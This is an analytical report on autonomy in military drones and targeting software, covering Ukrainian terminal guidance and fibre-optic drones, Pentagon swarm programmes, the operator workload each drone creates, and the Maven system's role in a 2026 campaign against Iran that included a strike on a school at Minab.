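In January 2024, a video showed a Russian Lancet-3, a winged attack drone, lock on to an armoured vehicle, turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War describes the case and quotes a Ukrainian developer who in May 2025 still called the technology "raw". He said his drones had trouble following moving targets and FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. A front-line pilot told Euromaidan Press that drones also had trouble with vehicles on uneven ground.

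Fog, snow and darkness make the camera image harder to read for both software and pilots. Decoys can also fool both, but a tracker only follows what the pilot has marked, so an inflatable tank has to deceive the pilot first. A drone that locks on successfully may still not destroy its target. The CSIS study reports that guided drones usually hit the tank, but not necessarily where its armour is thin.

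Once the radio link is lost, the pilot cannot call off the attack. The drone keeps going even if soldiers climb out of the targeted truck with their hands up or an ambulance stops beside it. In choosing the target, the pilot therefore delegates the final part of the attack to the drone in advance, for perhaps fifteen seconds.

### Hit rates and costs

The claim that terminal guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed comes from the CSIS study, for which Kateryna Bondar interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and companies, some of which sell the modules. A former member of an FPV team published a lower-tech but more direct measurement in War on the Rocks, based on his record of the team's sorties in late 2024 and early 2025. In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence published results from a test range in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*.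 Brave1 is the state's programme for defence start-ups.

| Result | Drones | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15% success | Most small FPVs, without guidance | Front-line operators interviewed by CSIS |
| 30–50% success | FPVs flown by highly skilled pilots | The same interviews |
| 43% of sorties hit the intended target | FPVs of one team | A team member's own count |
| 70–80% success, up from 10–20% | Drones with autonomous navigation | Soldiers and companies interviewed by CSIS |
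| Six of seven makers passed | Guided drones against a moving vehicle | Ministry test; two hits in three attempts to pass |

The size of the claimed improvement depends heavily on the baseline. A rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent multiplies the hit rate by between three and a half and eight, but 70–80 percent is less than double the rate of the team that hit its target in 43 percent of sorties. Several interviewees agreed on the figures, but their agreement is weaker evidence than a comparison of hit rates with and without the module, using similar crews and targets.

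The ministry's test was stricter in some ways. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, acquire a lightly armoured moving vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. The developer's cameras had failed at that distance sixteen months earlier, so the result is real progress. But three attempts per maker are too few to estimate the hit rate precisely. If every module hit 60 percent of the time, at least six of the seven would still pass in almost one out of four such tests. The ministry's account also doesn't mention jamming.

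Terminal guidance would be worth buying even if the true gain were much smaller. A $100 module raises the price of a $400 drone by a quarter, so it pays for itself once the hit rate also rises by a quarter, for example from 43 to 54 percent. Counting the crew's time and the danger of every extra launch would strengthen the case.

The ministry says successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the beginning of 2026, but gives no starting number. If there were a hundred a month at the start, a tenfold rise would still be tiny in this war. Ukraine planned to build at least eight million drones in 2026, after about five million in 2025, according to StrategyPage's *Winning*, a secondary source. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make drones with AI, and the state's online marketplace lists 46 AI products, according to the defence ministry figures in LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли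 як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), but these figures don't measure how many strikes use the products.

Earlier forecasts were too optimistic, or at least premature. In March 2025, Bondar estimated in Breaking Defense that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought that year, up from 0.5 percent. In June, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was using such drones at scale. Trench Art, a commentator's newsletter, reported in July 2026 that short-range FPVs began to get AI guidance on a large scale in 2025 and that larger winged drones followed in 2026.

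### Keeping the link with a cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a glass fibre thinner than fishing line from an onboard spool as it flies. Video and commands travel through the fibre, so there is no radio signal to jam, and hills do not block the picture. The pilot can see the target until impact, and can change the aim or turn the drone away.

Russian forces began using these drones widely in mid-2024, while their engineers were still struggling with machine vision. The Institute for the Study of War notes that the idea is old, since armies have used wire-guided missiles for decades. Ukraine then had to catch up. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that Ukrainian industry had concentrated on targeting software while Russia chose the simpler approach, which proved far more effective.

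Fibre-optic models now make up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). By the Guard's own count, its drone crews have hit more than 316,000 targets since the full-scale invasion began (Ukrinform, *Дрони Нацгвардії уразили понад 316 тисяч ворожих цілей із початку вторгнення*, 2026).

A 10-kilometre spool of fibre-optic cable weighs roughly a kilogram, and longer spools weigh more. The drone could otherwise use that weight for explosives or a larger battery. The fibre can catch on a tree or break in a sharp turn, and the enemy may follow a strand left in a field back to the crew.

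| | Fibre-optic control | Terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Control at impact | Pilot | Software |
| Calling off the attack at the last moment | Possible while the fibre holds | Possible only if the radio link survives |
| Jamming on the way to the target | No effect on control | Can still stop the drone before the lock |
| Moving targets | Pilot follows them by eye | Software may lose them |
| Range | Length of the fibre | Reach of the radio, plus the guided stretch |
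| Main cost | Weight and a cable that can break | About $50–100 for a module |
| Pilot training | Full manual skill | A day or less for the automatic functions |

Fibre-optic cable does not make pilots decide faster, so the National Guard's switch to it suggests that its pilots are usually fast enough when they can see. This evidence is limited because the 70 percent figure counts drones in use rather than targets hit. It also covers only one force, whose choice may partly reflect what manufacturers could deliver. The defence ministry, meanwhile, wants to spread automatic guidance as widely as possible.

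A third remedy is a better radio. *В Україні випробували нові FPV-дрони, стійкі до РЕБ*, from Головне в Україні, describes a ministry test in which drones from eight makers flew up to 25 kilometres under several kinds of jamming, and some hit their targets. Like the fibre, a better radio leaves the whole attack to the pilot, but the enemy can respond with a better jammer.

### Longer distances and faster targets

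Drones that fly a thousand kilometres into Russia can't use a fibre-optic link. They have to cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border, which also disrupts satellite navigation. They find their way by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, and a route may have more than 1,000 waypoints. One operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, told CSIS that he receives a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages for each flight. Analysts choose the target long before take-off, so the drone's autonomy lies in navigation.

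In early 2025, the Lyutyi's final approach was still mainly manual. By June 2026, the defence ministry was describing drones that switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach and recognise military equipment in their video, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). This recognition can help a drone find the aircraft or launcher its planners chose, but it could also let the drone choose a different one.

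Speed is a better argument for automatic steering in interceptors, the small drones that Ukraine sends up against Russian Shaheds, which are long-range, propeller-driven attack drones. If an interceptor and a Shahed approach each other at a combined 100 metres per second, a video delay of a fifth of a second means they are 20 metres closer than the operator's screen shows. That is several times the Shahed's wingspan, so automatic steering in the final approach clearly makes sense even without jamming.

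An operator chooses the target earlier, when there is more time. In Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov explains that the operator selects the Shahed with one click, and the interceptor then flies to it and guides itself in. The ministry says 95 percent of the process is automatic, according to UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*. The UNN headline describes drones "autonomously" downing Shaheds, but in this article too, an operator selects the target.

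Fedorov's statement differs from the opinion article in The Cipher Brief, which says that Octopus, another Ukrainian interceptor, needs no human approval for each interception. The two accounts may concern different drones, so his statement neither refutes nor supports the article. The claim that Octopus works without such approval needs a better source.

### When the operators are the target

A drone crew has to sit within range of the fighting, often near an antenna that reveals its position. The Cipher Brief reports that an unnamed Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week to Rubicon, Russia's elite drone unit. Forces News' *Ukraine can't concentrate forces due to Russia's developed precision warfare strategy* says that a report by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence institute, confirms that Rubicon deliberately hunts drone operators,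 but the passage it quotes has no casualty figure.

Replacements are scarce. According to The Cipher Brief, many front-line units have only 50 to 60 percent of the soldiers they should have, and Fedorov has said that 200,000 troops are absent without leave. Terminal guidance helps mainly by reducing the skill a pilot needs. CSIS heard that soldiers can learn the automatic functions in half an hour to a day, while manual FPV flying takes extensive practice.

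This autonomy does much less to reduce the size of the crew. People still have to prepare the explosive, watch for jamming, fly the drone to the target area and approve the strike. Because each drone needs several people, having one person supervise several robots is still a long way off.

Fedorov says Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield." He wants them to control drones from anywhere in the country in the near term, and ultimately wants full drone autonomy. Remote control would make crews safer, but it would also lengthen the connection and add places where it could fail. It is also hard to combine with fibre-optic drones, whose cable runs back to the launch site, although a relay there could in principle pass the signal to a distant pilot.

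The ministry said in its statement on the September tests that a human "still makes the decision to carry out a strike," although the second goal sounds as if it would remove people from that decision. Both can be true if full autonomy means that the drone takes off, navigates and attacks by itself after a person has ordered the strike. The soldiers and officials CSIS interviewed described roughly this in 2025, with as much autonomy as possible and human input limited to the decision to attack. Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon at the time, so the goal could be read either way.

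### Do drones already choose their own targets?

Terminal guidance follows a target that someone has picked. Automatic target recognition software searches the image for objects, sorts them into classes such as tank or truck, and tracks them. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit described by CSIS, can distinguish between infantry, artillery, armoured vehicles, civilian cars and minivans. Its maker says it detects and locks on to targets from a kilometre away. A pilot can treat these detections as suggestions. If the software instead sends its choice directly to the steering program, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon with few other changes.

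Claims about how autonomously a drone attacked are hard to check from outside. Video of a drone diving on a truck looks the same whether a pilot or a program locked onto the target. A captured computer may show what the software could do, but not necessarily how the crew used it.

The most serious reports concern Russia. In May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist observed Russian drones flying in a group of six, with coloured wings that apparently helped them recognise each other. The Institute for the Study of War relays reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in test groups of two to six. They reportedly navigate by the terrain, choose their own targets and strike without human approval. The institute does not claim to have confirmed these reports. Tyuvik, a light Russian attack drone that was entering serial production at about the same time, is more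 conventional. Its developers say the operator chooses the target and the drone completes the attack.

*Defining Autonomy* is inconsistent about whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous drone. It first states that nobody has fielded one that handles the whole task alone, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. Several pages later, in a passage urging the United States to move faster, it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The reports on the Russian group drones don't justify going beyond the first, more cautious statement.

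Ukraine has made similar claims. In May 2025, Fedorov announced a "mother drone" that carries two FPVs up to 300 kilometres and can find and strike targets autonomously. The Institute for the Study of War judged that its autonomy was unclear, since it was still being tested in combat. RBC-Ukraine's headline about the September 2026 tests, *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* ("The drone finds and destroys the target by itself"), also claims more than the tests support. The ministry did require each drone to "detect and acquire" a vehicle, but its account does not specify whether the pilot or the software locked onto the target. Hitting an assigned vehicle on a test range also does not show that a drone can choose correctly between an army truck and a farmer's.

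As a middle course, a person can choose an area and let the drone choose the target inside it. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to guide drones to the right area first and let them search from there if the link fails. He is more worried about sending a drone 200 kilometres on its own, because a navigation error could leave it searching for targets among Ukrainian troops or civilians.

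## The Pentagon's drone swarm programmes: many machines for each operator

A Ukrainian attack drone needs a crew of three to six. The Pentagon wants one person to be in charge of dozens or hundreds of drones, and since 2023 it has set up several programmes to buy and develop such drones. It needs the autonomy mostly because it plans to have far more drones than people to fly them, although officials often describe the programmes as a race against faster opponents.

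### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator in August 2023. To keep pace with China, the programme was supposed to deliver several thousand expendable autonomous air, land and sea vehicles within two years. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) quotes Hicks as wanting platforms that are "small, smart, cheap, and many."

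Flying many drones at the same time requires autonomy, because a force that adds a thousand drones with a pilot each has to find a thousand pilots. The US Army trains operators of its larger drones for at least a year, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The target for the number of machines therefore created a demand for autonomy, without anyone having to show that pilots were too slow. Experts cited by Bajak thought people would inevitably end up in supervisory roles.

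Replicator had delivered only hundreds of drones by its deadline in August 2025. Most were Switchblades, flying munitions that cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. The programme fell short on "cheap" and "many", and also on "smart", because an operator picks the Switchblade's target.

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed two officials who had worked on Replicator, and both blamed bureaucracy. Hicks had not given the programme a separate budget line because she hoped to avoid new bureaucracy. The money therefore came from the armed services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and then one office managed the purchase of the Switchblade aircraft while another managed the purchase of its explosive.

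### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

In 2025, the Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the successor to Replicator. Raheja's *$55 Billion for Autonomous Warfare* places it within US Special Operations Command. Officials have said little about what DAWG does (DefenseScoop, 2026), but the administration asked Congress to increase its budget more than 240-fold.

| Stage | Money for DAWG |
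|---|---|
| Received for fiscal year 2026 | $225.9 million |
| Requested for fiscal year 2027 | Up to $54.6 billion |
| House committee's bill | $1 billion |
| Senate committee's bill | $3 billion, possibly on top of the ordinary request |

Most of the requested money depended on budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending with a simple majority. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that $53.6 billion of the reconciliation request was for drone production. If all of that was for DAWG, only about $1 billion was in the ordinary budget, the amount the House committee approved. The exact split is uncertain, because McDougal (2026), in *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*, counts the whole $54.6 billion as lost without reconciliation.

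Critics in Congress object more to the funding method than to the drones. The House committee called the use of reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation money for defence, the Pentagon had committed only half of it. A sudden $54 billion might therefore have bought drones more slowly than a smaller annual sum.

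Republicans have been working on a smaller package with $60 billion for the Pentagon, but McDougal expects most of it to go to needs created by the war with Iran, particularly munitions. Congress has until 11 December 2026, when temporary funding expires, to agree on the ordinary budget, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that without the reconciliation money "we just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast" (Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*). Even so, the House bill would more than quadruple DAWG's budget, and the Senate's would multiply it by at least 13.

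### Drone Dominance

A separate programme, Drone Dominance, has produced much larger orders than Replicator did. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 with a plan to spend $1 billion on small, low-cost drones. Manufacturers compete in rounds called Gauntlets, and those with higher scores receive larger orders.

The Shrike 10 Fiber, from the Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British partner Skycutter, won the first round of the competition, which was meant to fill the American arsenal quickly. It scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up, on criteria that included ease of use and speed of production. Each drone has its own pilot, who controls it through a fibre-optic cable, so the design does not reduce the number of pilots needed.

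Later tests rewarded more autonomy. Defense News reports that the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros, a Californian start-up whose Archer AI has terminal guidance, and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Neros says the Archer flies itself to "an operator-selected target", so a person still chooses the target for each attack. Published accounts of the scoring criteria don't mention the number of drones per operator, and manufacturers have little reason to increase it if it earns no points.

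### Operators for 1,000 drones

Buying thousands of drones doesn't require one person to fly several at once. If a crew of four can launch one attack drone every half hour during an eight-hour shift, it uses 16 drones a day. At that rate, 63 crews, or 252 people, could fly 1,000 drones in a day without any autonomy. Ukraine works roughly like this on a larger scale. Steckler reports that it deploys about 9,000 drones a day and trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025.

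The calculation changes if all 1,000 drones must fly at once, for example to overwhelm a fleet's defences. The fan-out formula divides neglect time by interaction time and adds one. The times in this table are invented, but they show how much each kind of autonomy saves.

| What the drones do by themselves | Neglect time | Interaction time | Drones per operator | Operators for 1,000 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
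| Nothing (joystick control) | 0 s | Constant | 1 | 1,000 |
| Follow a route | 60 s | 20 s | 4 | 250 |
| Search an area and call when they find something | 600 s | 20 s | 31 | 33 |
| Search in groups of 50 that take orders as a unit | 180 s per group | 60 s per group | 200 | 5 |

Route-following saves 750 operators, autonomous searching saves another 217, and group commands save 28 more. Almost all the savings come from autonomy in flying and searching, and none of these steps lets a drone decide to attack. Pilots in *FleetScape* could manage roughly nine to twelve drones each, so the fleet would need 84 to 112 operators, which is between the second and third rows.

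These numbers are minimums, because an operator at the formula's limit is busy every second of the shift. Engineers often plan for operators to be busy no more than about 70 percent of the time. At that level, an operator could look after 21 searching drones instead of 31, and the force would need 48 operators instead of 33. Round-the-clock operations would need at least three shifts.

The formula also assumes that the drones' calls are spread evenly, but during an attack many come at once. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 drones find a possible target within the same minute, and each approval takes 20 seconds. Each of the 33 operators then has nine or ten requests, and the last drones wait about three minutes before anyone looks at their request. A truck driving at 36 km/h covers almost two kilometres in that time.

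When approvals pile up, there are too few operators to review them in time. The commander could stagger the attack or bring in extra people for those few minutes. Operators could also approve a whole column of vehicles at once, though they would check each vehicle less carefully. The remaining option is pre-delegation, in which the commander authorises drones in advance to attack anything matching a description. A commander who planned staffing around the quiet hours will find this option tempting.

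### What trials have measured

The largest American test of one person controlling many robots was OFFSET, which ran from 2017 to 2021. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted small infantry units to use up to 250 small drones and ground robots in a city. Research teams tested their systems at Army training sites with mock towns, and the last test was at Fort Campbell in late 2021.

In a Pentagon drone swarm programme, one team's commander supervised more than a hundred vehicles through a virtual-reality display. The commander gave orders such as "watch this building", and the software chose the robots and planned their routes. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker estimated the commander's workload from body-worn sensors, among other measures. The estimate frequently crossed the threshold for overload,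 but the commander still completed the missions.

At a hundred vehicles per commander, a force of 1,000 would need ten commanders. That is close to the last row of the table because in both cases the commander dealt with groups and tasks instead of individual machines. Planning a real force around this ratio would be rash, however. The commander belonged to the team that had built the system and knew it far better than an ordinary soldier would. Printed tags stood in for many of the things the robots had to find, which made recognition much easier than it is in a war. The ratio also leaves out the people who set out the vehicles, changed their batteries and collected those that crashed.

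In combat, each operator controls far fewer drones. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukrainian soldiers using software from the company Swarmer typically needed a crew of three to send out three drones together, or one person per drone, where they would otherwise have needed nine people. Steckler found that swarms in Ukraine remain immature, are vulnerable to jamming and operate under at least one pilot's control. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian maker of guidance modules, called the state of swarming "overstated".

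Even one drone can be too much for a person who already has another job. From 2014 the US Army paired crews of Apache attack helicopters with Shadow reconnaissance drones. Steckler, who served in a squadron that flew them, writes that the crews were already overloaded and had no attention to spare for troubleshooting a drone. An earlier pairing, in Iraq in 2006, worked better. Its commander said mission success rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent when helicopters and drones worked as a team, though this was his own estimate and not a controlled comparison.

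### What DARPA asks researchers to build

Two DARPA initiatives from 2026 aim to make robots less dependent on operators and distant computers. *Rój dronów ma myśleć. Nie trzeba będzie sterować każdym dronem z osobna*, an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, describes both. One would move some of the processing into the robot's own materials, sensors and control circuits, so that it can react without sending data away and waiting for an answer. This would reduce delays and the effect of lost links, even for a single robot.

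The other initiative concerns robots that organise themselves as a team. Some might scout while others carry cargo, relay radio signals or act as decoys. If one is destroyed, the others should change the plan without waiting for detailed instructions.

Engineers often use a kind of auction to divide tasks among drones. Suppose three drones have to inspect three buildings. Each drone calculates how long it would take to reach each building and sends the figures to the others, and the drone with the shortest time to a building gets that job. If the drone assigned to the second building stops responding, the other two bid again for it. No central computer assigns the work, so the enemy cannot stop the team by destroying a single machine. But the drones still have to communicate, and jamming can split them into two groups that both send a drone to the same building and leave another uninspected.

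Calls for proposals influence research long before anything is built, because scientists choose projects partly by what they can get funded. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, examine Pentagon grant solicitations addressed to AI researchers from 2007 to 2023 and describe the funding as "enlistment". If a call is for robot teams that work without constant guidance, requests to an operator count against a proposal, and applicants will promise fewer of them. A researcher who wants to study when a robot should stop and consult its operator has a weaker application, even if the findings would be just as useful to a soldier. A group that proposes better radios or faster pilot training may not be eligible.

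Swarm programmes don't always reduce the human role. OFFSET's call covered research on how humans work with swarms as well as on the swarms' own abilities, which is partly why researchers measured the commander's workload. The newer initiatives could do the same by requiring every team to report how often operators intervened, how long they took and how many mistakes they caught.

### The argument from rivalry

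Supporters of weapons that attack without human approval often argue that a country may dislike them but would be unsafe as the only one without them, because an opponent that doesn't wait for that approval will be faster.

The Cipher Brief's article on human review starts with computer security, where the argument that review can be too slow is strongest. It cites an industry tracker showing that the average time between the publication of a software flaw and the first attack exploiting it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A company that waits a week for a repair to be reviewed may be too late. The article is more hesitant about weapons, where a mistake can kill someone, and calls for different rules for reversible and irreversible actions.

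Drones also differ from software attacks because they have to fly to their targets. Suppose 200 of them appear 10 km away and approach at 30 metres per second. The defenders have about 333 seconds before they arrive. If five operators split the drones between them and take 10 seconds to approve each shot, they need 400 seconds, and some of the drones get through. If one officer instead spends a full minute deciding whether the whole group is hostile, the defenders still have more than four and a half minutes to shoot. Human approval is too slow in this example only because it is repeated for all 200 drones, although a single decision might miss a friendly drone flying among the hostile ones.

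At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Michael described a space-based interceptor that could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Seconds count in this missile defence example, but it doesn't justify removing human approval from drones that search for trucks.

The argument also assumes that the opponent has removed the human step, or soon will. Reports of Russian drones that choose their own targets remain unconfirmed. Chinese engineers can make drones fly together. In 2017 a state-owned electronics company flew 119 small winged drones in formation, and in 2020 it showed a truck that could launch 48 from tubes. In 2022 researchers at Zhejiang University sent ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest using only onboard cameras and computers. These demonstrations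 don't show whether the Chinese army would let a swarm attack without human approval, or whether the drones would still cooperate under jamming.

China's advantage in manufacturing is much better documented. Steckler reports that Chinese companies make more than 80 percent of the world's commercial drones and 90 percent of those sold in the United States. Letting American drones attack without an operator's approval would not close that gap. He also cites reports that Chinese soldiers are training to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. Drones deceived in this way could attack decoys, and removing the approval step may only make them do so sooner.

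Neither government can inspect the other's software, so both have to guess from budgets, parades and leaked documents. A Chinese planner who wanted more autonomy could point to the American request for $54.6 billion, even if Congress approves only a small part of it.

### When both sides are fast

The main reply is that two fast systems can escalate a mistake into a battle before anyone intervenes. For example, a patrol drone could mistake a flare for a missile launch and fire at the boat it came from. Drones guarding the boat, programmed to return fire, would then attack the ship that controls the patrol drone, and the ship's defences would respond. Each machine would have followed its rules, but people would have died before the officers on either side learned about the flare.

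RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, explored this in a wargame and published the results in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. In the game, the United States and its allies confronted China and North Korea in an East Asian crisis where autonomous weapons were widely used. The weapons' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also thought machines would be worse than people at recognising when an opponent was trying to back down.

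This is fairly weak evidence because it comes from a single game in which people decided how the imaginary machines would behave. Different rules, such as having drones withdraw when uncertain, might have produced a calmer result. The game makes accidental escalation plausible, but it can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

Drones can also make a crisis less dangerous. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone over the Gulf. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. It helped that nobody had been on board and that the president had time to change his mind. A swarm with standing orders to return fire would also have no crew on board, but it would leave a president no time to reconsider.

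Steckler would allow full autonomy for some defensive tasks, such as stopping a missile headed for a city, but he expects that carelessly delegating attacks to machines would make war more likely. He admits that the line between defence and attack is blurred, since a Ukrainian unit that attacks to push Russian troops back could be described as doing either.

### Why adoption is slow

Budget requests and speeches can make swarms seem closer than they are. Some of the obstacles are technical and affect cheap drones most. The best object-recognition models that run on small onboard computers perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Better sensors and processors are heavier and need power that large aircraft can supply but small quadcopters cannot. Steckler therefore thinks the military may end up with many cheap drones under human control and far fewer large autonomous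 ones. That would be a problem for the swarm plans, because the most numerous drones would still need the most operators.

American manufacturers also struggle to make drones cheaply. One manufacturer quoted by Steckler says building them in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because the government restricts Chinese components. One exception is SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees. It won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

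Replicator came with no new doctrine or organisation, so units received drones without guidance on how to use them. Crews also need batteries, radio frequencies and airspace clear of their own side's artillery fire. More autonomy would reduce the number of pilots needed, but not necessarily the number of mechanics. In Ukraine, the catapults that launch larger drones break after about twenty launches, according to an American company's representative.

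The Army's pairing of Apaches and Shadows lasted until 2025, although some units had started leaving the drones behind when they went to war. Officers had little reason to report that the pairing wasn't working, and Steckler's squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the idea. This experience may have biased his account, but it suggests that units can be ordered to have drones and still not use them.

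Testing also takes time, and the Pentagon has chosen to do less of it. In May 2025 it cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president called for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon has not expanded its capacity to evaluate AI to match. Faster approval may not lead to faster use. In 2024, during the fighting with the Houthis, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI software update because he was unsure how the system would behave in combat.

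Some delays are unrelated to how fast people think. According to pilots' reports cited by Steckler, permission to fire took about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Stricter rules and extra layers of approval caused the increase, and a commander can change both without buying robots.

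## Targeting software: how much time a person has to approve a strike

Planning an air strike used to take analysts hours of comparing images, looking up old reports and filling in forms. Software can now do much of this in minutes, but a person still approves each strike. That person counts as being "in the loop" however briefly they look at the target. Critics worry that the software supplies targets faster than people can check them, so that approval becomes a formality.

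### What Maven does

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because analysts were "drowning in imagery" from drones, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Maven now combines more than 150 kinds of data. It turns them into a proposed strike roughly as follows:

1. It brings satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals together in one display.
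2. Image-recognition software marks objects that look like vehicles, launchers or other things of interest.
3. A commander asks for a list of targets of a certain type, such as radar stations, and the software ranks them by strategic importance.
4. It recommends a weapon for each target and drafts a legal justification.
5. After the strike, it reads the damage reports and produces a new list.

The last step takes only minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The ranking and drafting relied on Claude, a language model from Anthropic. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models.

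People work on a strike both before and after the targeting software, Maven, is used. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) lists intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (who match targets with weapons), lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Because Maven comes between the first intelligence reports and the later reviews, a mistake in an old report can reach the lawyer in a file that looks tidy and complete.

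The parts of such a system can fail in different ways. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another. Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60 percent of the time, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Such errors matter a great deal when the software searches for camouflaged trucks, but much less when the target is a building that has been in a database for years, because the danger then is that the database is wrong.

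### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After three weeks the American campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures cited by Newsmax. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total after one month at 13,000, or about 430 a day. Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, found that far more sites were targeted in the first days than in any recent American or Israeli campaign (The Intercept, 2026).

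Officials credit AI with much of this pace. Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the “Kill Chain”* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, as saying that people would always make the final decisions but that AI could turn work of hours or even days into seconds. The Los Angeles Times' sources describe a smaller gain, with much of the work of preparing target lists shrinking from hours to several minutes. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that, in exercises, 20 soldiers using Maven did work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures describe how quickly staff can prepare a target, but not how long anyone spent checking whether it was the right one.

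Former officials described the usual checks in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike, sources say*. A fixed site such as a naval base goes on a list that Centcom has built up over decades, and military lawyers examine the list. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers recheck each target and flag anything odd for closer analysis. This description of normal practice doesn't prove that anyone followed every step in February 2026.

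### Minutes per target

The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets, so any estimate of their time depends on assumptions. The calculation itself is simple:

minutes per check = reviewers × minutes each works per day ÷ (targets per day × checks per target)

The table assumes that each reviewer works a 12-hour shift without a break and does nothing else.

| Reviewers | Checks per target | 300 targets a day | 500 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day |
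|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 48 min | 29 min | 14 min |
| 20 | 3 | 16 min | 10 min | 5 min |
| 10 | 1 | 24 min | 14 min | 7 min |
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 min | 1.4 min | 43 s |

The figure of 20 reviewers comes from the exercises and may be far too low for a whole campaign. The last two rows match the size of Centcom's civilian-harm team before and after the Pentagon cut it from ten people to one. The team advises on how to avoid killing civilians.

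Some of these times are too long, because reviewers also have to examine the targets they reject. If the software proposes two targets for every one that is struck, each time in the table halves. Meals, meetings and phone calls reduce the time further. But staff could check the first day's targets well before the war. If 20 reviewers spread the final check of 1,000 targets over two days, they had 29 minutes for each instead of 14. This extra time presumably shrank as the campaign used up the targets prepared in advance.

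In 15 minutes, a person can compare a building's label with a recent satellite image, but probably cannot ask another agency about an old report and get an answer.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. UN and Iranian officials put the toll at 168 or more. According to The Intercept, the United States was the only party to the war using Tomahawks. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, although earlier news reports said a preliminary military review in March found the United States was likely responsible.

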